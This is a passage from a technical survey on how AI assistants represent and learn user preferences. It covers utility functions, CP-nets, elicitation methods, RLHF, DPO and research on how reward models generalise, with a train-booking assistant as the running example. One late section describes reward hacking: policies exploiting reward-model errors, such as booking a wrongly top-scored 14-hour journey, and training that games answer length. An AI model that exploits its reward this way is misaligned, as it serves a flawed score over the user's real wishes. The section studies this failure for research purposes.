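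*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains the result that comes closest to addressing preferences. The result requires good performance only on average over a set of tasks, which are bets on what will happen after certain actions. If two histories call for opposite bets and an agent's memory does not distinguish them, the agent must do badly on at least one. This applies to an assistant's knowledge of preferences if the traveller's reaction counts as part of what happens. Suppose two travellers see the same timetable, and one has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a booking on the slow train, the other a 10 per cent chance. An assistant that can tell them apart predicts correctly nine times in ten, while one whose memory is the same for both is right only half the time on average.

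So an assistant that serves different people well needs to register the differences between them that affect the right choice. As Nayebi points out, if no task tests a distinction, no such theorem can show that an agent must make it. If trains A and B are the only ones ever on sale, the assistant needs to know only whether each traveller values an hour at more or less than 30 euros. It can hold that information as a labelled number in a settings file, as part of a user embedding or as a pattern spread across a network's activity, and any of these would satisfy Nayebi's theorem.

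## Formal languages for preferences and what they cost

An assistant that stores preferences in a form people can read and change needs a language for writing them down. The simplest is a complete ranking of the options. If train tickets differ in ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the train is direct and whether the fare is refundable, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of ticket. Ranking them by comparing two at a time could take a traveller about 8,770 comparisons even with the best possible method, or about 24 hours at ten seconds each.

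Other languages allow shorter descriptions because most preferences follow patterns. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak call an attribute *preferentially independent* of the others if a person ranks its values the same way whatever values the others are fixed at. If someone prefers blue cars to red ones in every brand, a single statement covers every pair of blue and red cars that are otherwise identical.

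### Additive and generalised additive utility

An additive utility function gives each value of each attribute its own number and adds them up:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

The total-cost formula for trains, with a minus sign in front, is a simple additive function. It is also *linear*, because every hour counts the same, but the duration part of an additive function can take any shape. For ten yes-or-no attributes, the traveller supplies 20 numbers instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. If every combination is on sale, the assistant can find the best ticket by picking the best value of each attribute separately.

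This brevity depends on the strong assumption that no preference depends on another attribute. As Brafman and Domshlak point out, anyone with an additive utility function who likes milk in their coffee must also like it in their tea. If milk improves the coffee more than sugar does, it must also improve the tea more than sugar does.

Generalised additive utility relaxes the assumption by adding up functions of *groups* of attributes, and the groups may overlap:

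V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(Z₁) + … + Vₖ(Zₖ)

Here each Z is a group of attributes. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, a holidaymaker wants a beach and outdoor pools in summer but a city and saunas in winter. The function V₁(location, season) + V₂(facilities, season) represents these preferences, with season in both groups. If each of the three attributes has two values, the two groups need four numbers each, which is no fewer than the eight in a single table. With ten yes-or-no attributes in nine overlapping pairs, the groups need 36 numbers, while a single table needs 1,024.

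The designer can choose how general the model is by choosing the groups. A single group containing every attribute can express any utility function, but it requires the full table of 1,024 numbers again. Comparing two options remains easy, since the assistant only has to compute two sums. Finding the best option among all combinations can be much harder, because groups that share an attribute must use the same value for it. For example, the best score for location might require summer, while the best score for facilities requires winter.

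Both languages require numbers, which people seldom use to describe their wishes. Brafman and Domshlak think that a system designer may take the trouble to specify such a function but that an online shopper is very unlikely to.

### A CP-net, step by step

CP-nets replace the numbers with conditional statements, each about the values of one attribute. The designer must first decide how to interpret these statements, because "I prefer direct trains" could mean that any direct train beats any train with a change, that a typical direct train beats a typical train with a change, or that a direct train is better when everything else is equal. CP-nets use the last reading, which is the least likely to attribute to the traveller something they did not mean.

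Consider a traveller who can leave in the morning or the evening and can buy either a direct ticket or a cheap one that involves a change. The traveller makes three statements:

- I prefer morning to evening.
- In the morning, I prefer direct to cheap.
- In the evening, I prefer cheap to direct.

The graph has one node for the departure time and one for the ticket, with an arrow from time to ticket because the preferred ticket depends on the time. To derive the order, start with the best option and change one attribute at a time:

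1. Morning-direct beats morning-cheap. Only the ticket differs, and the statement about mornings applies.
2. Morning-cheap beats evening-cheap. Only the time differs, and the traveller prefers mornings.
3. Evening-cheap beats evening-direct. Only the ticket differs, and the statement about evenings applies.

By transitivity, the complete order is morning-direct, morning-cheap, evening-cheap, evening-direct. This order agrees with the remaining comparison between options that differ in a single attribute, morning-direct and evening-direct.

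No additive function can produce this order, because it would have to give direct a higher number than cheap for morning tickets and a lower one for evening tickets. The CP-net expresses the order in three sentences, but they also commit the traveller to ranking the worse morning ticket above the better evening ticket (step 2), which the traveller may not have considered. A traveller who objects to this has stated the preference for mornings too broadly and should add a condition to it.

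CP-nets can also leave options unranked. Suppose the traveller adds that they prefer a window seat to an aisle seat. The assistant cannot rank a direct morning train with an aisle seat against a cheap morning train with a window seat, because each is better in one respect and the traveller has not said how much a window seat matters compared with a direct train.

Comparing two options can take a lot of computation even when the preference statements determine which is better. To show that one option beats another, the assistant has to find a chain of single-attribute improvements from the worse option to the better one. In a large net, the chain may be very long and may change the same attribute several times. Brafman and Domshlak report that the difficulty depends on the shape of the graph and that the problem is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer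 can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

Many assistants never need to answer this question. To list one train above another, an assistant only has to check that the lower one does not beat the higher one, which is easier. If the graph has no cycles, the assistant can quickly sort a whole timetable without contradicting any of the traveller's statements. It faces the harder question when it must be sure of an improvement, for example before it exchanges a ticket the traveller already holds.

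| Language | Entries for ten yes-or-no attributes | Comparing two options | Finding the best of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 1,024 | Immediate | Immediate |
| Additive utility | 20 | Two short sums | Fast |
| Generalised additive utility | 36 with nine overlapping pairs | Two short sums | Can be hard, depending on how the groups overlap |
| CP-net | 19 if each attribute depends only on the one before it | PSPACE-complete in general, and some pairs stay unranked | Fast if the graph has no cycles |

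### How much information a preference can contain

No language for preferences can be short, easy to compute with and able to express any preference. This follows from a result by Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, about *monotone* utilities, which never fall when an option improves on some objective. Suppose a procedure must find an option with the highest total utility for two people, with a probability of at least two thirds, whatever their monotone utilities are. In the worst case, the number of bits it must communicate grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

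The proof uses options that do equally well on exactly half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. None of these options dominates another, so monotonicity allows a person to approve of any combination of them. With 6 objectives there are 20 such options, and with 20 objectives there are 184,756. Two people each approve of an arbitrary selection, and the best option is one that both approve of, if there is one. Finding it would reveal whether two arbitrary lists share an entry, which computer scientists already knew takes communication proportional to the number of possible entries.

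The bound is on how much information a system needs, however it represents preferences. A network trained on past choices would need to get the same amount of information from those choices. The bound is therefore not an objection to explicit representations in particular, though people often treat this kind of requirement as one. It also applies only to exact answers in the worst case, when people's approvals follow no pattern. Any practical system, explicit or learned, has to assume some pattern.

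Zilberstein and colleagues assume linear utilities, so the minimum number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of objectives times the logarithm of the required accuracy. In their heart-transplant study, about 40 questions per person were enough for six objectives, and the resulting weights predicted 75.8 per cent of each person's further answers on average. But a fixed set of linear weights can't represent the preferences of a traveller who prefers direct trains only in the morning. The method will still produce weights for this traveller, and they will be wrong for part of the day.

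### Do people think in numbers?

*Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) argues that numerical models fit badly with how people think about their preferences. People can easily say that they prefer more holiday to less, but not that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28. The paper takes this point from earlier psychological work, which also suggests that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Its own three studies examine how people respond to different ways of stating preferences.

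In the first study, 32 participants, mostly students and researchers in information technology, expressed preferences about 27 holidays, which combined three locations, three kinds of accommodation and three types of trip. Participants ordered and rated both complete holidays and individual features, such as "Alps" or "camping", then rated how much effort each task took and how much they liked it. Ordering all 27 holidays took the most effort and was the least popular. Ordering or rating individual features took little effort and was fairly popular.

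In another task, participants moved from holiday to holiday by changing one feature at a time, first to find their favourite and then, from there, to find their least favourite. For 34 per cent of participants, the best and worst holidays shared at least one feature. Under an additive utility function, this should not happen to anyone who cares about all three attributes, because the worst holiday would have the worst value of each. Pommeranz and colleagues conclude that treating attributes as independent does not suit everyone. However, a participant who did not care about accommodation could have left it unchanged when moving from best to worst, so 34 per cent may overstate how common dependencies between attributes are.

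The same study also contains evidence for adding up numerical ratings. For each participant, the researchers calculated two rankings of nine holidays, one by adding the participant's ratings of the separate features and the other from their ratings of the complete holidays. Participants gave the two rankings similar average scores for quality, 6.03 and 6.19. So people can apparently supply useful numbers as simple ratings, at least when there are only three attributes, though they find it unnatural to state exact ratios.

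The second study examined how much detail people volunteer. Forty-one participants judged 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people online. They had to give a thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral rating, and could then continue to a six-star rating, a face whose expression they could adjust, and finally free text. In most cases they stopped after the first rating. They gave more detail about items they knew, owned or had an opinion on. The average level of detail, on a scale from one to four, was 2.19 for things they owned and 1.83 for things they did not. If the same holds for travel, an assistant will get the least detail about unfamiliar journeys, where it also has the fewest past choices to learn from.

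In the third study, eight people tried four prototypes for stating job preferences and then worked in two groups to design their own. The prototypes included a conversation with a virtual agent and a board of movable notes. Participants wanted to see their interests, their preferences and the matching job offers side by side, and to watch the offers change as they adjusted their interests and preferences. The study is suggestive at best, because it had few participants and they entered the preferences of a fictional 35-year-old father instead of their own.

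### Asking only what the decision needs

A system usually needs only the part of a person's preferences that determines the decision. To choose between trains A and B, where one is an hour faster and the other 30 euros cheaper, it needs to know only whether an hour is worth more than 30 euros to the traveller. The objection that formal languages take too much work assumes that the system needs the whole preference.

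*Minimax regret* turns this idea into a procedure, which Craig Boutilier and others used for preference elicitation in 2004. The assistant keeps a set of all the utility functions that fit the traveller's answers so far. The maximum regret of an option *x* is the most utility that the traveller could lose by getting *x* instead of the best option:

maximum regret of *x* = max over *u* of [ max over *y* of *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*) ]

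Here *u* ranges over the remaining utility functions and *y* over the available options. The assistant recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a third train, C, is also available, and the assistant knows only that an hour is worth between 0 and 60 euros to the traveller.

| Train | Price and duration | Total cost at 0 euros an hour | Total cost at 30 euros an hour | Total cost at 60 euros an hour | Maximum regret |
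|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 euros, 3 hours | 60 | 150 | 240 | 30 |
| B | 90 euros, 2 hours | 90 | 150 | 210 | 30 |
| C | 72 euros, 2.5 hours | 72 | 147 | 222 | 12 |

With this formula, a train's regret is always greatest at one end of the range. Train A would be 30 euros worse than B if an hour were worth 60 euros, and B would be 30 euros worse than A if an hour were worth nothing. Train C is never more than 12 euros worse than the best train, so the assistant should book C if it cannot ask the traveller anything.

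If the assistant can ask questions, it might ask whether the traveller would pay 30 euros to arrive an hour earlier. If the traveller would, an hour is worth between 30 and 60 euros, and the maximum regret of B falls to 3 euros. If not, the maximum regret of A falls to 3 euros. The possible loss was 12 euros before the question. Further questions about these trains could save the traveller at most another 3 euros, so the assistant can reasonably stop and book.

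This guarantee holds only for the trains on sale. Suppose the traveller said yes, and next week has to choose between two trains, one an hour faster and 45 euros more expensive. An hour could be worth 30 or 60 euros, so either choice could cost the traveller 15 euros. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore estimate the utility function itself, so they can reuse it when the options change. A traveller's assistant could instead ask another question next week, if the traveller is available. The guarantee also depends on the total-cost formula. If the traveller hates changing trains and the formula ignores changes, the real loss could be much greater than 3 euros.

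### Criticising examples

An assistant can use minimax regret to decide when to stop asking about the attributes in its model, but not to find out which attributes the model is missing. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, note that people are often unaware of a preference until they see an option that violates it. For instance, a traveller may not think to mention airports until the system proposes a connection through one they dislike.

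*Example critiquing* uses this tendency. The system shows a few real options, the user criticises one of them ("like this, but cheaper"), and the system selects new options in response, repeating the process until the user is satisfied. Some systems have no separate preference model and look for products that are similar to the current favourite and meet the latest criticism. Others add each criticism to an explicit model. SmartClient, a travel-planning system, shows up to 30 itineraries along with the accumulated preferences, which the user can revise at any time. According to Pu and Chen, an explicit model allows a system to avoid products the user has already ruled out and to suggest products that draw attention to attributes the user has not yet mentioned.

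Showing several options also compensates for errors in the model. If the user has stated *d* preferences, and the numerical penalty for violating each one may be wrong by a fraction ε in either direction, the number of options that guarantees that the user's best one is on display is

t = ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))ᵈ

With errors of up to 20 per cent, eight options are enough for five preferences and 58 for ten, however large the catalogue is. The formula applies to models that add up the penalties or use only the largest one.

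A system can also choose examples that draw out unstated preferences. These should be options that are not the best under the current model but probably would be if the user had one more preference. For example, the system could show a train that is slightly slower than the rest but has a quiet carriage, because a traveller who values quiet will then say so. Pu and Chen describe an experiment in which 40 volunteers used a search tool with or without such suggestions. Those who saw them stated significantly more preferences and made significantly more accurate decisions. In another experiment, 36 volunteers tried two ways of criticising products. They chose more accurately and with less mental effort when they could compose their own criticisms than when they picked from a list the system proposed.

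These experiments support using good examples and flexible criticism, but they did not compare systems with and without an explicit preference model. The participants were also shopping for themselves and were present to criticise what they saw, whereas an assistant that buys tickets unattended receives no criticism until after it has spent the money.

### Learning what to ask

Minimax regret and the explicit versions of example critiquing require the designer to choose the form of the preferences in advance. If that form is wrong, the system may also ask the wrong questions. A traveller whose wishes depend on the time of day may put two different values on an hour, and an assistant that assumes a single value will treat one of the answers as a mistake.

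In 2024, Carlos Martin, Craig Boutilier, Ofer Meshi and Tuomas Sandholm proposed *model-free* elicitation, in which a system learns what to ask without assuming a fixed model of preferences. A booking assistant could learn from many earlier travellers' records which question is most likely to improve the final booking. It might learn to ask about luggage before price, even though nobody has written a formula connecting the two.

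In return, the designer gives up some guarantees and the assistant needs records to learn from. The designer can no longer guarantee, for example, that a booking is within 3 euros of the best one, because that guarantee came from the total-cost formula. The assistant can still store the answers it collects in readable form. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to ask questions and keeping a profile made up of the questions and answers. A traveller could read such a profile and correct an entry, but if a learned function turns the profile into bookings, the traveller could find out what the correction changes only by testing it.

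## Learning the behaviour directly

Designers can also fit a system's behaviour to data without a preference model. The data may be the user's past choices, other people's choices, or people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. These judgements allow the fairest comparison between designs, because researchers can use the same judgements to train a system with or without a separate score for its outputs.

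### Imitating recorded choices

Imitation learning treats each past decision as an example to copy. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, training adjusts a policy π so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a situation and aᵢ is what the person did in it. For the network fitted to 300 bookings, the situation is the day's timetable and the action is the train the traveller booked.

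Imitating people reproduces their mistakes as well as their wishes, so developers do not always want a faithful copy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should contain information about the misconception, but should not present it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

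Imitation also requires examples of good behaviour, which can be expensive to produce. Rafailov and colleagues note that people can often choose the better of two answers more easily than experts can write a good one.

### Recommending what similar users chose

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what someone will like from the choices of other people. Suppose a traveller has never taken a night train. The assistant finds the 50 customers whose past bookings are most like the traveller's, and 40 of them took the night train when it was on sale. The assistant recommends the night train, although it has no record of why those customers chose it.

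Another version, matrix factorisation, gives each user *u* a list of numbers *p* and each item *i* a list *q* of the same length. It multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Training adjusts all the lists until the scores match the recorded choices. If the traveller's list is (2, −1) and the night train's is (1.5, 0.5), the night train scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A day train with the list (0.5, 1) scores 0, so the assistant recommends the night train.

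The traveller's list is a user embedding. Its positions have no names because applying the same rotation to every user's list and every item's list leaves all the scores unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine whether the first position stands for price, comfort or a mixture of the two.

Collaborative filtering works well for tastes that many people share. It can fail a traveller who resembles other customers in most ways but cannot manage a change of platform, because the most similar customers may change trains without difficulty. A weight on changing trains would solve this problem, but collaborative filtering has no such weight to set.

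### Fitting a score to comparisons

A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text *y* gives π(y | x), the probability that the model will answer prompt *x* with *y*. To adapt the model to people's preferences, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer is better.

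The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, assumes that each answer has a numerical reward *r* and that the difference in rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal rewards, people pick each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 2, people pick the one with the higher reward 88 per cent of the time. A reward model that scores train A at 0.7 and train B at 0.4 predicts that people will choose A 57 per cent of the time.

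To fit a reward model, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs:

loss(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is high when the model gives the rejected answer a much higher score.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward model in a second stage. Developers train the policy to produce answers with high rewards, but penalise it for moving away from a *reference model*, which is usually the language model as it was before this training:

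maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted to.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy on the pairs without fitting a reward model first. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the two-stage objective has an exact solution:

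π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted in favour of high rewards. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The loss then contains only the policy and the reference model:

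loss(π) = − average of log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the *implicit reward*. Training raises it for preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

For example, suppose a model can recommend only train A or train B. The reference model recommends A 20 per cent of the time, and the reward for A is higher by 1, which means people prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If β is 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, so the probability of A rises to 65 per cent. One can recover the difference in rewards from these probabilities: 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80)] is about 1.

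The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that DPO does not completely eliminate reward modelling. Anyone with the probabilities from the trained model and the reference model can calculate the implicit reward. Still, the trained model counts as learned behaviour because it does not use that reward when it answers.

### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can express every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant does not matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted judgements nor the best policy.

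*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two-stage route and DPO produce the same policy under three conditions. The reward models and the policies must be able to express the same set of reward functions, training must find the exact optimum, and the language model must be able to represent the best policy. The result holds for any number of pairs. A separate reward model cannot add information about what people want, because its only evidence of their judgements is the same pairs. If one route works better in practice, the reason must therefore be different data, imperfect optimisation, or a difference in how the trained models generalise to new cases.

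Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods stop being equivalent when the reference model strongly disfavours the answers people prefer. In the train example, setting β to 1 strengthens the penalty, and the best policy then recommends A only 40 per cent of the time, even though most people prefer A. But the DPO derivation does not require the best policy to favour A. If the pairs reflect the true proportions of people's preferences, DPO's optimum also recommends A 40 per cent of the time. The example is better understood as a warning about both methods, since a policy can reach the optimum and still give the worse answer more often.

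Both routes also depend on the assumption that a single score can represent people's comparisons. No such score exists for the booking assistant that picked whichever train was better on two of three criteria, because its preferences formed a cycle. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, point out that cycles can also appear when designers pool several people's judgements, even when each person is consistent. Their method uses the comparisons directly and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For a cycle of three trains with equally strong preferences, that policy picks one at random, each with a probability of one third, though few travellers would want an assistant to choose this way. Behaviour can thus reflect comparisons that no utility function represents.

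### How well the two kinds of reward generalise

Researchers can test a reward by checking how often it ranks the preferred answer of a new pair above the rejected one. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with separate reward models, which the literature calls "explicit". They used three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and six collections of comparisons:

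- HH-RLHF, conversations with an AI assistant
- Chatbot Arena, conversations in which users compared two models
- UltraFeedback, answers to varied instructions, which GPT-4 judged
- Nectar, also answers to varied instructions that GPT-4 judged
- WebGPT, answers to questions from an online forum
- a set of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback, then tested them on new pairs from the same collection and on the other five collections. The two were about equal on the same collection, where the separate model won 52 per cent of the comparisons. On the other collections, the separate model won more than 90 per cent.

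Across the experiments, including two further ones that changed only the prompts or only the answers, the implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model on unfamiliar data, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. When the researchers trained the smallest model on HH-RLHF, both rewards scored 70.8 per cent on new pairs from that collection, but on the other collections the separate model scored 64.1 per cent and the implicit reward 59.7. But after training on Chatbot Arena, the smallest model's implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the separate model on UltraFeedback and Nectar.

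The difference also affected the models' answers. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to pick the best and worst of a model's own answers, then trained the model further on those pairs. After two rounds, judges preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 in 13.9 per cent of comparisons with the separate reward model and 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward. Both figures are corrected for answer length.

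In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same pairs and the same loss for both kinds of reward. They then tested the rewards on new pairs of the same kind, pairs with different wording, and pairs on different subjects. To change the wording of the chat data, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the answers or translate them into French or Spanish.

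| Training data | Test | Accuracy of separate reward model | Accuracy of implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
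| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten points better on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, the two were about equal on other subjects, but only because both were close to chance.

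A simpler experiment shows the problem with wording more clearly. Razin and colleagues gave language models statements to agree or disagree with, and trained separate reward models and implicit rewards to score four ways of agreeing above four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so training had made the implicit rewards favour disagreement in almost every new wording.

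Razin and colleagues explain this by how each reward is computed. A separate reward model takes the language model's *hidden representation* of an answer, a long list of numbers that captures much of its meaning, and applies one weight to each number. If training changes only these weights, a single training pair changes the reward of a new answer by an amount proportional to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

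where *h* is the hidden representation and the dot means multiplying position by position and adding up. The new answer's reward rises if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. At any point in an answer, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so training that makes "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely. An answer that means the same as a preferred one can therefore lose reward if it uses different words. Razin and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the hidden representations stay fixed and every training answer is one token long. They proved that the implicit reward is then no better than guessing on pairs of tokens that did not appear in training, while a separate reward model can still rank them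 correctly. The same weakness appeared in their experiments, which did not keep the representations fixed.

This account fits the results on new wording better than those on new subjects. It predicts that a separate reward model will lose its advantage on a new subject, but doesn't explain why the implicit reward should be ten points better. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. Their smallest model, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83 per cent on reasoning problems with a separate reward model and 72 per cent with the implicit reward. The advantage of implicit rewards on new subjects is therefore much less certain than their weakness with new wording.

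Implicit rewards may also rank a model's own answers better than a separate reward model does. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, took 500 pairs of answers from a model trained with DPO and asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was better. The model's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of the pairs, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model fitted to the same data and 65.6 per cent for one fitted to about nine times as many pairs. This test involved only one language model and relied on another model's judgements, but it resembles a booking assistant ranking its own proposals.

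More recent results agree with Lin and colleagues' findings, but they are not from controlled comparisons. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4, while four separate reward models of similar size averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. These models differed in their training data as well as in the kind of reward. The controlled comparisons by Lin, Razin and Chen and their colleagues all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the gap persists in much larger ones.

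### Is judging simpler than doing?

Another reason to fit a separate reward model, Swamy and colleagues propose, is that recognising a good result is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. Similarly, the classic argument for inverse reinforcement learning over behavioural cloning is that if the reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces, a learner should need fewer examples to find the reward than to copy the behaviour.

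On this view, fitting the reward model first narrows the search. The second stage then has to consider only policies that are best for some fairly simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. Both methods would reach the same result with unlimited data, but the two-stage method would need less data than DPO.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained two models with the same DPO loss, so that differences in the training method could not explain the results. One model learned directly from the human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a separate reward model to the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and trained on the best and worst. When GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries, the model trained using the separate reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether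 the researchers used all of the comparisons or only a fraction. Reward models much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked out the best summaries almost as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is indeed simpler than writing them.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than doing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so there was little to plan. A round of training with a separate reward model improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, they scored each summary by how many of its words appeared in the same order in a reference summary. Anyone able to judge by this standard would have to know the reference summary, and so could copy it out. A separate reward model brought no improvement on this task.

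These are good tests, because the explanation could have failed them. But they only measure how well the trained policies perform, and Swamy and colleagues also use the explanation to account for why implicit rewards rank new pairs less accurately. Razin and colleagues present strong evidence that an implicit reward doesn't have to learn to produce good answers before it can recognise them, even though it consists of the model's own probabilities.

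Razin and colleagues' test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding one. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993, slightly above the separate reward model's 0.980. Yet the model behind the implicit reward generated no correct routes, even for the networks it was trained on.

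This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose the reference model produces a correct route once in a billion attempts. Training could triple the probability of correct routes while barely changing the probability of incorrect ones. The implicit reward would then be reliably higher for correct routes, but the model would still produce one only three times in a billion attempts.

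Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and doing may explain why policies trained in two stages perform better, but they reject it as an explanation for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards. For a booking assistant, the argument for a separate reward model is therefore strongest when good options are hard to construct. Checking that a ten-city itinerary stays within budget and allows enough time for each connection is much easier than planning it. When the assistant only has to choose between trains A and B, judging and doing are the same task.

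### Policies that exploit errors in the score

The main drawback of a separate reward model is that training a policy against it also rewards the policy for exploiting the model's errors. Suppose developers fit a reward model to choices between trains that take two to four hours, and the model gives its highest score to a 14-hour journey for 10 euros. The error does no harm while the assistant considers only trains in the two-to-four-hour range. But a policy trained to find the highest score in the whole timetable will learn to book the 14-hour journey.

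This does not always happen. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names errors of this kind as the weakness of the two-stage route and compares that route with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the two-stage run, the reward and the policy's win rate against the reference model rose together, with no sign of a decline. The paper suggests that errors in the reward could have limited the improvement without reversing it, but this run does not show whether they did.

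The decline appeared with DPO instead. As training moved the model further from the reference model, its win rate rose to a peak and then fell, even though it kept getting better at ranking new pairs of answers. DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers, and the more the model changes, the less its own answers resemble that set. Before the decline, DPO had the higher win rate for a given distance from the reference model, so in this experiment it was the better choice for small changes but riskier for large ones.

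Implicit rewards can also be exploited when developers train against them. Chen and colleagues used a model's implicit reward to choose the best and worst of 16 answers to each prompt, then trained the model further on these pairs. The best answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst. When the researchers trained on an equal mix of these pairs and the original ones, judges preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 19.1 per cent of the time. Correcting for length reduced this to 15.9 per cent, so much of the apparent success had come from longer answers. Subtracting a small penalty for each character from the reward lowered the uncorrected rate to 17.7 per cent and raised the corrected rate to 19.0 per cent.

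The size of the correction also matters, since doubling the penalty shortened the answers by more than a third and reduced the corrected win rate to 14.9 per cent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can push training towards others. For example, penalising length might produce short but overconfident answers. The paper extends its analysis to implicit rewards.

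### A separate score that nobody can read

In these experiments, an "explicit" reward model is one with its own output. The separate models that Razin and colleagues trained apply a few thousand unnamed weights to a few thousand unnamed numbers. These models pass at most two of the four tests of explicitness, because people cannot read a preference in them or change one preference without changing others.

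The experiments are therefore evidence for computing a score separately when wording varies or when good results are easier to recognise than to produce. None of them compared learned behaviour with a weight vector, a CP-net or a written profile, any of which a traveller could correct without retraining.

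## Acting well in new situations

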